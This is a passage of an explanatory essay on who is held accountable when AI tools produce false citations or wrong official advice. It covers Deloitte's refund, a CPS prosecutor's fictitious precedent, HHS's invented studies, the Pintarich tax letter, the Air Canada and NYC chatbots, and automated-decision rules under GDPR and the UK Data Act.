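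The province changed its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after the story broke, and its tender forms on 15 January. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* quotes the new wording. Bidders must "fully declare all intended or potential uses" of AI in the work. The government can assess the risks before or after it awards the contract, and can order the supplier to restrict or disable AI functions. The minister responsible, Barry Petten, says the government can also audit a supplier's use of AI and refuse permission for it.

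Few other provinces go as far. Alberta asks companies to document their use of AI in case of an audit, and Saskatchewan and Nova Scotia require openness about AI in technology contracts. Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no provisions when The Canadian Press asked. Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors* reports that Canada's federal purchasing department now requires suppliers to disclose any use of AI in advance. The UK government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* leaves the choice to buyers, who "may wish to require suppliers to declare" it.

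The Australian case gives some reason to doubt that a declaration at the tender stage would prevent false references. Deloitte and the department had discussed AI, assessed the risks and agreed on a tool. A tender form would have recorded that use correctly. The citation work came months later, when a team was preparing a document to send, and nobody would have thought to list it in a bid. A second declaration on delivery, covering each task for which staff used a chatbot, would have been more likely to catch it.

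A checking clause could go further and require the supplier to hand over a copy of every cited source, with the name of the person who compared it with the text. Rishniw asked for something similar after the errors became public, writing to Deloitte on 27 August that she expected "your personal assurance" that the firm would verify the final report before sending it back. The corrected report needed further changes the following February.

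### Has any government enforced these terms?

The only known repayment in these cases came from an ordinary payment term, under which the last instalment was due for a report of acceptable quality. The repayment did not require a clause about AI. Rishniw asked for the money and Deloitte paid, so no court had to decide what the contract required. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the health department said in March 2026 that it was "reviewing options related to compensation", but no refund appears to have followed. The tender wording quoted by The Independent covers disclosure and control but not repayment. No government appears to have used a clause on AI disclosure to penalise a supplier.

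A refund of this size gives a firm only a weak financial reason to check. Suppose checking a report's references costs A$3,000, one report in ten contains fake references, and outsiders notice the fakes in half of those reports. A firm that never checks would then repay A$97,587 on one report in 20, or about A$4,900 per report on average. That is more than the cost of checking, but if outsiders noticed the fakes in only a quarter of those reports, it would be cheaper not to check. Bad publicity adds considerably to the firm's losses, and for a firm of Deloitte's size it probably matters more than the refund.

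The Australian government has stronger powers than the right to ask for a refund. Its standard contracts require suppliers to report significant events, including matters that could harm the government's reputation. Deloitte told the Finance Department that it did not think the errors or the press coverage counted as a significant event under the contract. Six days later, Rishniw wrote to Deloitte saying that the errors created "reputational risk" for the department.

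Contracts also include a supplier code of conduct, and a breach can lead to cancellation. In October 2025 the Finance Department asked Deloitte what it had done to check its other work for similar errors. It also asked all federal agencies that had recently hired the firm whether they had concerns. In December the department was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, and employment officials said they might seek more money if the department found a breach of the code. No outcome appears to have been published.

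The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for a Senate hearing, states that three successive reports on large consultancy contracts recorded no breaches of the code. But those reports cover only contracts worth A$2 million or more, so they would have left out Deloitte's welfare review whatever the inquiry found. The briefing also lists several larger contracts that Deloitte held in late 2025.

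The government has used its power to exclude a supplier, though not over AI. In August 2024 it suspended McNair yellowSquares, a research company, for just over a year from the panel of approved advisers through which it had hired Deloitte. An investigation found that an employee had broken company policy. The company dismissed the employee, its managing director resigned, and it introduced spot checks and improved its data validation.

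## Invented sources before the courts: a British prosecutor and a US health department

Journalists and academics found most of the false references described so far, and the consequences depended on politics or a contract. In 2026, however, two government documents with false sources came before judges. In England, a prosecutor's written reasons for taking a child to trial cited a precedent that does not exist. In the United States, the health department's new funding rules cited studies that apparently do not exist. The English judges let the prosecution continue, while the American judge blocked the rules.

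### The decision to prosecute LYC

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. In April 2024 police arrested a boy, called LYC in court documents, over an allegation that he had raped his sister when he was 11 and she was seven. The CPS decided in October 2025 to charge him, and in February 2026 his solicitors asked it to reconsider. On 21 April Ravinder Dhillon, a senior Crown prosecutor, decided to continue the case and compiled the written record of his decision. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), which follows the judgment closely.

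LYC, acting through his mother, asked the High Court for judicial review. The CPS emailed Dhillon's written record to LYC's lawyers on 7 October, less than two weeks before the hearing. They found that it referred three times to a 2024 Court of Appeal decision, R v J, which does not exist. Both sides agreed on that by the time of the hearing.

A lawyer can look up a recent Court of Appeal case in a few minutes on a free public database. Dhillon, the Chief Crown Prosecutor and whoever prepared the record for disclosure had 24 weeks between them to do it. As in most of the earlier cases, someone on the other side was the first to check.

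Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, quotes the judgment at length. The title is slightly misleading, because the CPS does not seem to have asked the judges to follow R v J. The judges learned of it because Dhillon's record was evidence of how she reached her decision.

### What the prosecutor said

In a witness statement dated 15 October, Dhillon said the citation was an error and she had been referring to R v JTB, a 2009 House of Lords decision. JTB would have been a sensible case to cite, because LYC was 11 at the time of the alleged offence and the Law Lords had held that children aged 10 to 13 could no longer argue in their defence that they had not known their act was seriously wrong. The two case names are also similar.

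The next day his lawyers applied to add a fifth ground to the claim. They argued that the legal propositions in Dhillon's record do not appear in JTB, conflict with CPS guidance and are wrong in law. If they were right on the first point, her explanation covers only part of the problem. Someone who confuses two case names will usually still state the right law, and that mistake does not easily explain a different year, a different court and principles that the intended case does not contain.

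The judges acknowledged the criticisms of her statement and added, "This was unsatisfactory". Bot Mutiny reads that sentence as criticism of Dhillon's explanation, while Rose reads it as criticism of the use of the fictitious case. The wording allows either reading, and the judges did not elaborate.

### Why the false precedent made no difference

Lord Justice Holgate and Mr Justice Wall gave judgment on 29 October. Their "firm answer" was that the citation had not mattered to the outcome.

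LYC's barrister had accepted that the real question was whether any principle in the record was wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance, and that several of the principles were uncontroversial. The judges had already considered those she disputed and found nothing wrong with them, so it no longer mattered which case Dhillon had cited for them.

For example, a prosecutor who writes that the age of criminal responsibility in England is ten, but cites an invented case for it, has still stated the law correctly. A defendant gains nothing by exposing the citation, because the court can find the real authority itself.

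The judges therefore refused to let LYC add the fifth ground. They gave him permission to argue two of his other grounds and then rejected both. On 3 November *The Guardian* reported that the youth courts were due to try him later that week.

### Where R v J came from

The judgment contains no finding about AI. According to both Rose and Bot Mutiny, the judges did not explain how the citation got into the record, and Bot Mutiny adds that they did not mention AI.

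*The Guardian* reported that it understood the false case to have come from an AI response generated during an internet search. The CPS told the newspaper that the error arose "from conducting legal research using the internet", which is consistent with that account but does not confirm it.

The account is plausible, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and a prosecutor in a hurry could take a case from one without deciding to use a chatbot. The CPS says it has a strict AI policy that forbids using AI to make legal decisions and requires people to check its output for accuracy. Staff can easily break such a policy by accident when an ordinary search returns AI text. Since the error, the CPS has also told staff to cite case law from trusted legal sources. Prosecutors should find this instruction easier to follow, because it applies however they found the case.

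### The duty not to mislead a court

English judges rely heavily on lawyers to state the law accurately, and they cannot verify every citation themselves. Lawyers therefore owe the court a duty that overrides their duty to the client. Barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court, and solicitors must not mislead it through their actions or omissions.

The leading ruling on how this applies to AI is the Divisional Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a very junior barrister had cited five fictitious cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor whose client was suing Qatar National Bank had relied on the client's own legal research, and 18 of the cases cited did not exist.

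The Divisional Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports, before using them in their work. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty. The judges compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work or for information from an internet search. Dhillon therefore had the same duty to check R v J whether the citation came from a chatbot, an AI summary or an unreliable web page.

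An earlier hearing in the housing case shows that a court can penalise lawyers over invented cases without proof that they used AI. Mr Justice Ritchie could not make a finding that AI had invented the five cases, the New Law Journal (2025) reported. He still ordered the legal team to pay wasted costs, which are costs that the other side incurs because of a lawyer's improper or negligent conduct, and referred them to their regulators. He was scathing about the solicitors' description of the inventions as "cosmetic errors".

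The mildest sanction is a public rebuke. A judge can also impose costs, strike out the case or refer the lawyer to a regulator, which can lead to the lawyer losing the right to practise. The New Law Journal's report of the later ruling lists contempt proceedings, which can end in prison, as a sanction for the worst conduct. The court can also refer a lawyer to the police, because deliberately using false material to interfere with the course of justice is a crime.

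Contempt requires more than carelessness. The Divisional Court thought the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, because she had either deliberately included false citations or used AI and untruthfully denied it. It decided against starting proceedings, partly because she was so junior, and warned that its decision was not a precedent. It did not think the solicitor's conduct met the threshold, since he had not known that the cases his client supplied were false. Both lawyers still had to answer to their regulators.

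### What the prosecutor and the CPS face

When the Divisional Court chooses a sanction, it considers, among other things, whether the lawyer promptly gave a full and truthful explanation and how the false material affected the case. Dhillon's citation had no effect on the result, but the judgment can be read to mean that her explanation fell short.

The High Court announced no sanction against Dhillon, and the CPS appears to have announced none either, saying only that it carried out an internal review. She could in principle face professional discipline, but nobody has said she will. The duty not to mislead the court applies most directly to her witness statement, because she wrote the April record to document a decision, not to persuade a judge. A regulator could separately ask whether it was competent to base part of a decision about a child on a case that did not exist.

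Accountability was at least easier to establish than in the Birmingham police case, because the record showed which prosecutor made the decision and the date her superior confirmed it.

In a similar case only months earlier, the CPS relied on two non-existent authorities in its written grounds of opposition to an extradition appeal by two Romanians. The Law Gazette reported that a junior barrister then repeated both citations in a further document. The CPS accepted in a letter of 3 March 2026 that the citations were inaccurate.

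Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* quotes the CPS telling the judge that the "immediate source" of the error may have been AI, but "the operative cause was human error in the failure to verify". This is a sound account of responsibility, and more candid than most of the organisations in earlier cases gave, but it keeps attention on the individual lawyer. The barrister who reused the lawyer's citations also failed to check them, and the CPS evidently had no step in its procedure that would have caught them.

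The CPS held an internal review, checked 78 of that lawyer's cases and reminded staff of their duty. It told the judge that this was an isolated incident. Dhillon compiled her record seven weeks after the March letter, and it isn't clear whether the reminder had gone out by then.

Brian Flanagan, a law professor at Maynooth University, told *The Guardian* that the error in LYC's case was "a serious failure" and that such mistakes are different when the lawyer works for the state, because of the state's immense power. That power is a good reason to hold state lawyers to a stricter standard. When a private litigant cites a false precedent, an opponent will normally check it. LYC's lawyers could check Dhillon's only because LYC had brought a judicial review and the CPS disclosed the record. Many people the CPS prosecutes will never see the equivalent document.

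Other errors do reach judgments. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a tracker of confirmed and suspected British cases reached 100 entries in October. LYC's case brought it to 101. Lee, the barrister who keeps the tracker, told *The Guardian* that this may be the "tip of the iceberg", since the lower courts never publish many of their decisions.

In another case from 2026, a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim's statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal rejected the offender's challenge to his four-year sentence but said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which draws on *The Guardian*, reports that the officer lost frontline duties. Here too, the defendant's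 outcome did not change, and any penalty fell on the official.

### Seven footnotes about "body literacy"

The American case concerned the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, a grant programme that Congress has funded since 2010. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the money goes to repeating projects that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the rest to developing and testing new ones. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which runs the programme, publishes a notice that sets the conditions, and organisations then compete for grants, according to *Planned Parenthood of Greater New York* (2025), a ruling in an earlier dispute over the programme.

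Over 72 hours in late June 2026, HHS published new notices and cancelled most of the existing grants. Public Citizen, which represents several of the plaintiffs, gives this timing in *Hennepin County v. HHS*. The department cancelled 53 of 67 grants, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026).

The new notices required every recipient to teach "body literacy", which HHS described as a clear understanding of how a healthy body functions. Two counties, a sex-education organisation and a Planned Parenthood affiliate sued on 14 July.

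HHS had supported this requirement with seven footnotes. Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, looked up every one and reported the results in a sworn declaration. Two of the articles did not exist in any journal. Three more had real authors who had published work with similar titles elsewhere, but the cited journals had never published those articles. The plaintiffs did not challenge the other two footnotes.

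The real articles did not support the claims either. HHS had cited one article for a statement about how adolescents make sexual decisions, but the nearest real article concerned rates of sexually transmitted infection among adults with several partners. HHS cited another for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. The real article reviewed family-planning methods that rely on tracking fertility.

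The better count is that two of the seven footnotes cited wholly invented articles and three were badly wrong references to work that exists, although Crosscheck writes at one point that all five "were not real". Judge Christopher Cooper of the federal district court in Washington, who quoted Talmor's findings in his opinion of 19 August, was more careful, writing that the studies "appear" either not to exist or not to support the claims HHS made. He was ruling at an early stage of the lawsuit and has not yet made a final finding.

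### The rule that an agency must have reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act, a federal law from 1946, requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court gave its best-known explanation of this test in 1983, after the government scrapped a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. The court found the government's reasons inadequate and held that an agency must examine the relevant evidence and explain how the facts it found led to its choice.

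Judges do not ask whether the policy is wise. Cooper wrote that HHS was "perfectly entitled to formulate its own views" on reducing teenage pregnancy, or even on whether to try. But it could not impose conditions that Congress had not intended, or that were unreasonable or unexplained.

False citations break this rule by leaving a reason without evidence. HHS made grants conditional on teaching body literacy. One of its reasons was that girls who learn it are more likely to abstain from sex, and its evidence for that claim was a study. If the study does not exist or is about something else, the claim is unsupported and cannot justify the condition. The two unchallenged footnotes would help only if they supported the same claim.

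HHS could not easily repair the gap in court. Judges assess an agency's decision on the reasons and evidence it had when it decided, so its lawyers can't normally add better studies later. The department had replaced the false references in its report on children's health and kept the report. To correct the notices, it would probably have to withdraw them, reconsider the requirement using real evidence and issue new ones.

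Even accurate citations on adolescent decision-making would not have shown that body literacy prevents pregnancy. Yet HHS applied the body literacy requirement to all the grants, including the three-quarters of the money that Congress had reserved for proven methods. HHS conceded in its own notice a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". Cooper observed that under earlier rules the agency would have struggled to fund such an approach from the reserved money.

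So the false citations were probably not decisive. An earlier ruling on the same programme also suggests that a court can strike down a policy for lack of evidence, whether or not someone has invented evidence for it. In October 2025 another judge, Beryl Howell, struck down a different set of HHS requirements, finding that the department had "contrived" them "out of thin air" from political preferences, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Cuts Trump HHS Teen Pregnancy Prevention Grant Conditions* (2025).

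Crosscheck argues that the false footnotes appeared exactly where the law required evidence and there was none, and that this was more than random sloppiness. The pattern is real, but it does not show that anyone meant to deceive, because chatbots invent more references on subjects with little published research. An official could have asked one for studies on body literacy in good faith and received false ones.

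### A suspicion of AI

Nobody has established that HHS used AI to write the footnotes. Cooper called false citations of this sort "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he did not find that an official had used a chatbot. He did not need to, because the evidence would have been just as inadequate if a person had invented the footnotes.

Techdirt's headline *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) misstates Cooper's one-page order, which bars HHS from implementing its policy and does not mention AI. Vohnoutka (2026), in *Community Health Grants Spared For Now*, reports more accurately that the studies may be AI-generated.

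The suspicion of AI use is still strong. People often cite the wrong journal, but they seldom invent whole articles by accident, so ordinary carelessness would be an unlikely explanation for two invented articles among seven footnotes. HHS does not appear to have publicly admitted using AI, so the evidence is weaker than in South Africa, where officials did admit it.

### What the injunction did

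In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) granted the plaintiffs part of what they wanted. A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that prevents harm while a lawsuit continues. To get one, plaintiffs generally have to show, among other things, that they are likely to win. Cooper thought the changes were "likely arbitrary and capricious", and he barred HHS from carrying out the 2026 policy until a final ruling, to the extent set out in his opinion. Howell set aside the earlier requirements, but Cooper has so far only suspended the 2026 policy.

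In the order, Cooper declined to reinstate the cancelled grants because that question probably belongs to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government, Education Week (2026) reported. The grants were worth about $67 million, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Blocks Trump and RFK Effort to Get More Teens Pregnant* (2026). An organisation that lost its grant in June could therefore win in August and still have no money to pay its staff. By 1 September, when the parties filed a report on the next steps, neither side had appealed.

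### Discipline for a person, or defeat for a policy

In the English case, a regulator could discipline Dhillon personally because she is a lawyer with professional duties, even though the prosecution was lawful. In the American case, Cooper reviewed what the department had done, and the policy was just as vulnerable whether a senior official, an intern or a contractor had written the footnotes. He did not need to identify the author, and the published accounts of the case do not name one. If that person is not a lawyer, there may be no professional regulator to complain to.

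Each form of accountability is therefore incomplete. The British court named the prosecutor who had relied on the false precedent, but LYC got no remedy for it. The American plaintiffs got an order against the policy, but it gives the official who wrote the footnotes little personal reason to check future ones. HHS could discipline that official, and the CPS could discipline Dhillon, but neither court required this.

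Differences between the two countries explain only part of the contrast. American judges have fined lawyers who cited invented cases, and English courts can quash a decision that rests on an important mistake of fact. Much of the contrast comes from what the false source was supposed to prove. Judges know the law or can look it up, so Holgate and Wall could test Dhillon's legal principles without R v J, but Cooper had no such way to find out whether body literacy makes teenagers more likely to abstain, and it was not his job to look for studies that HHS had failed to produce.

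If Dhillon had cited a psychiatric report on LYC that did not exist, the High Court could not have supplied the missing evidence, and her decision would have been in much more danger. If HHS had cited an invented precedent for a correct statement of law, Cooper could have ignored the citation and applied the law. Most government documents rely far more on facts than on precedents, so a false study is usually a greater legal risk to an official's decision than an invented case. An invented case may still be the greater risk to a government lawyer's career.

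## Letters, decisions and public chatbots: who is bound by what the software says

In LYC's case, everyone accepted that a prosecutor had decided to take him to trial, and the argument was about her reasons. When software composes an official letter and the official sends it unread, a public body can argue that it made no decision at all. The Australian tax office won on that argument in 2018, so a taxpayer who thought he had settled an interest bill of about A$335,000 still owed most of it.

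### A payout figure nobody meant to offer

Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the tax office told him he owed A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$821,000 was tax and the rest interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest, which the law sometimes allows. The request went to an officer in Hobart, Ian Celantano, who spoke to Pintarich by phone in early December.

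Their accounts of the call differed on one point. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with". Celantano wrote in a note that the tax office wanted the tax paid while it considered the interest. Pintarich asked for something in writing to take to his bank.

Celantano typed some details into a computer system that held hundreds of template letters. The system generated a letter, and another office sent it out before Celantano had read it. The letter, dated 8 December and bearing the name of a Deputy Commissioner of Taxation, said the tax office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January. It called this a "payout figure" that included interest. The sum was the tax plus about A$17,000. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter to lend him money, and he paid on the last permitted day.

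When the accountant asked in February whether the matter was closed, Celantano replied that he was still reviewing the interest. In May the tax office refused to cancel most of it and demanded A$344,604.90 within 14 days. It later told Pintarich that it had issued the December letter in error, and in 2016 it cancelled a small part of the interest. Pintarich applied for judicial review, arguing that the Deputy Commissioner had already used the power to cancel the interest in December 2014 and could not use it again with a different result.

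### Two judges against one

All three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) agreed with Pintarich that the letter meant he would owe nothing more if he paid this sum. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington still ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act that expresses it. The letter was the outward act, but the trial judge had found that Celantano reached no conclusion about the interest, and Pintarich did not challenge that finding. Celantano wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel more than A$75,000, and no other official had considered the request.

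The two judges took their test from a 1999 refugee case about a tribunal member who signed a ruling and gave it to his staff on the day the applicant's adviser sent in more arguments. The question there was whether the member had finished deciding, and nobody doubted that he had thought about the case. The judges acknowledged this difference but saw no reason not to apply the test to Pintarich. They accepted that the result might seem unfair and that people might feel unable to rely on official letters, but they thought such mistakes were unlikely to be common.

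Justice Kerr disagreed. He would have asked whether an authorised official was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority, was handling this request and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him with an official who dictates a letter and signs it without checking, missing a mistake made in transcription. He pointed out that a court's order is still an order even if it fails to express what the judge intended. He also wrote that the expectation of human thought behind a decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because government computers already made decisions in bulk.

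The majority had a serious reason for caution. Parliament had allowed the tax office to cancel interest only if it was satisfied that certain circumstances existed, and no one had been satisfied that they did. But the tax office could have argued that the letter was a decision with a legal flaw, which can sometimes entitle an agency to decide again, and it chose not to. Unfortunately, under the argument it used instead, the less attention an official pays to a letter, the more easily the agency can disown it. Kerr's doubt that such letters would stay rare looks sound now that any official with Copilot can produce one in a minute.

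The judges had themselves raised a possible claim in contract or in estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. All three then agreed that it was too late for Pintarich to make such claims, because the tax office would have brought different evidence at the trial if he had made them then. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, as Campbell (2018) reported in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*. A writer for The Tax Institute (2018), a professional body, complained that asking whether a decision existed was "practically of no help in the administration of a modern taxation system". Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* reports that the tax office considered the ruling consistent with earlier authority.

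### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference.

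Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims and treated this one as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a claimant must show that the other side owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another.

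He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. He made two arithmetic errors of C$10, each in the airline's favour, so Moffatt should have received about C$20 more. As Kerr would have expected, the order still bound the airline to the wrong figure.

Moffatt sought compensation for relying on careless words, so the tribunal had to ask only whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care. It did not matter that nobody at the airline had reached a conclusion about his fare. Pintarich asked the court to treat the tax office's words as the use of a legal power. He might have done better with a claim like Moffatt's, but he would have had to show that the tax office owed him a duty of care.

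The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* is better known than its legal weight warrants. No court has to follow it. Hedley (2024), introducing the case to other legal scholars, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

### New York City's business chatbot

Kevin Kim, who ran New York City's department for small businesses, alluded to the Air Canada case at a panel discussion in March 2024 and said, "That can't happen to government." He meant that a government could not risk losing people's trust. The remark appears in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024).

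New York City announced a pilot chatbot in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023). It was meant to give business owners reliable information from more than 2,000 official web pages. At the end of March 2024, The Markup and a local newsroom, THE CITY, published the results of their tests. The chatbot said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in New York. It also said landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which the law allows only in rare circumstances. These errors all favoured the business asking, at the expense of workers, customers or tenants.

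Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a more prominent warning against using its answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024) reports that a spokesperson for the city's technology office defended the service by pointing out that the site encouraged users to double-check. Rivers had rejected much the same defence from Air Canada a few weeks earlier.

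In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to general questions about its services. The city's auditors then tested it for the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). When they asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It could not help when they asked about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered when they wrote "5 year old kid". The auditors pointed out that such failures might most affect people who speak English as a second language.

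The technology office claimed that more than 95 per cent of answers were accurate. The auditors replied that the office had left some questions out of the calculation, and that including them would have put the rates for August 2025 between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent. If those rates held for the roughly 2,200 questions asked in July and August, between about 160 and 330 did not get an accurate answer. The auditors also reported that 71 per cent of the feedback was negative, but only 70 people gave any, and dissatisfied users may be more likely to respond.

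Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said that cutting it could save about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had noticed it in press coverage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and put a notice on its page that the "beta test has ended". It had been giving advice for more than two years, and neither the reporters nor the auditors identified a business that had got into trouble by following that advice.

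### Why a public authority is harder to hold to its word

If a café owner had believed the chatbot and kept a tenth of her waiters' tips, the waiters could still sue her, because the tips are theirs by law and the city can't give them away. At most, the chatbot's answer might get her a smaller penalty or compensation from the city. Air Canada could have honoured its chatbot's promise by paying for the discount itself, but public bodies often have no power to honour what their chatbots promise.

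American courts have been strict about this for decades. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against a retired Navy welder who had asked government staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him an out-of-date rule, and he lost six months' payments by following it. The court held that wrong advice could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised. In 1988 New York's highest court had ruled that a developer could not rely on a building permit the city had issued by mistake, and the developer eventually had to remove the top 12 floors of a Manhattan tower.

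English courts are somewhat more generous and can sometimes hold a public body to a promise, under a doctrine called legitimate expectation. But the promise must be clear and unqualified, and a court will not normally make a public body act outside its powers. A chatbot's answer on a page that warns visitors not to rely on it would probably not count as a clear and unqualified promise.

A claim for compensation has its own difficulties. Rivers based Air Canada's duty of care on its commercial relationship with its customer. Someone who reads free information on a government website has no such relationship with the government and would need another basis for the duty. Judicial review rarely produces compensation, because a successful claimant usually gets only a fresh decision from the same authority.

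Courts have good reasons not to let an official's mistake change the law, since other people's rights and public money are at stake. Those reasons are weaker when the claim is only for compensation. A city, like an airline, chooses to put a chatbot on its website, and it can check the answers far more easily than a café owner can. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that gaps in regulation would leave some people harmed by AI without redress.

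### When the law treats a decision as automated

The Australian judges asked whether there had been enough human thought for a decision to exist. European data protection law assumes there was a decision and gives the person affected extra rights if no human played a real part in it.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies alongside the newer EU AI Act, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Britain's former version, quoted in Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling*, was nearly identical. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) links an €825 million fine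 for Uber to Article 22.

A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid the rule by having a person sign at the end. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without protection, because SCHUFA would say that it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain the score.

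Britain replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now let software alone make most of its significant decisions, but it must tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and have a person intervene. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health.

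The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has published draft guidance on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says the person should review the decision while it can still change, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the relevant data. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should record what the person did. Typing in the data does not count as involvement. The guidance may change, because the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final version as forthcoming in mid-November.

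### One refusal letter under each rule

Suppose Maria claims a British benefit that is closed to anyone with more than £16,000 in savings. She has £1,600. A benefits officer gives her application and bank statements to a chatbot. It misreads the figure and drafts a refusal, which the officer signs.

If the officer opened the bank statements, compared them with the letter and also misread the figure, a human made the decision. Maria can challenge it like any other wrong decision. The Australian judges would all call it a decision, and the ICO would probably consider the officer's involvement meaningful.

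Now suppose it was the sixtieth letter of the afternoon and the officer looked at nothing else. She still meant to refuse the claim, and that may be enough for the Australian majority, who did not say how much thought a decision needs. If she sent the letter without reading it, as Celantano did, nobody reached a conclusion and Maria's claim is still undecided. Maria might be glad of that, but she would have no refusal to appeal against. If the chatbot had mistakenly drafted an award instead, the department could try to disown it after Maria had spent the money.

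A British court does not have to follow *Pintarich*. It would more likely apply the Carltona principle, treat the signed letter as the minister's decision and ask whether that decision was lawful. Officials must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies this duty to information from AI systems. The officer had the right figure in front of her and did not look at it. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons add that an official who has a choice between several outcomes may not reduce it to accepting or rejecting an algorithm's recommendation.

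*Moffatt* would matter only if the software had given Maria advice. If a public chatbot on the department's website had told her her savings were too high to qualify, and she had waited six months to apply, her position would resemble Moffatt's. But she would not be the department's customer, and benefit rules usually limit how far payments can be backdated.

In an EU country, Maria could argue that the officer's signature was a formality and that the decision was solely automated. If she were right, the department would generally need legislation allowing it to decide claims this way. She could also cite the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the chatbot's recommendation was itself the decision, because the officer drew on it so strongly. This argument is less certain to work, because the ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another, not a draft letter written inside one office.

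Under the British Act, the officer's authority to change the letter would not be enough, because she never considered the bank statements. The refusal was solely automated by the ICO's draft criteria. That would make it unlawful only if it relied on Maria's health records or other sensitive data without meeting the stricter conditions. The department would have to tell Maria about the automated decision and let her ask for a person to review it.

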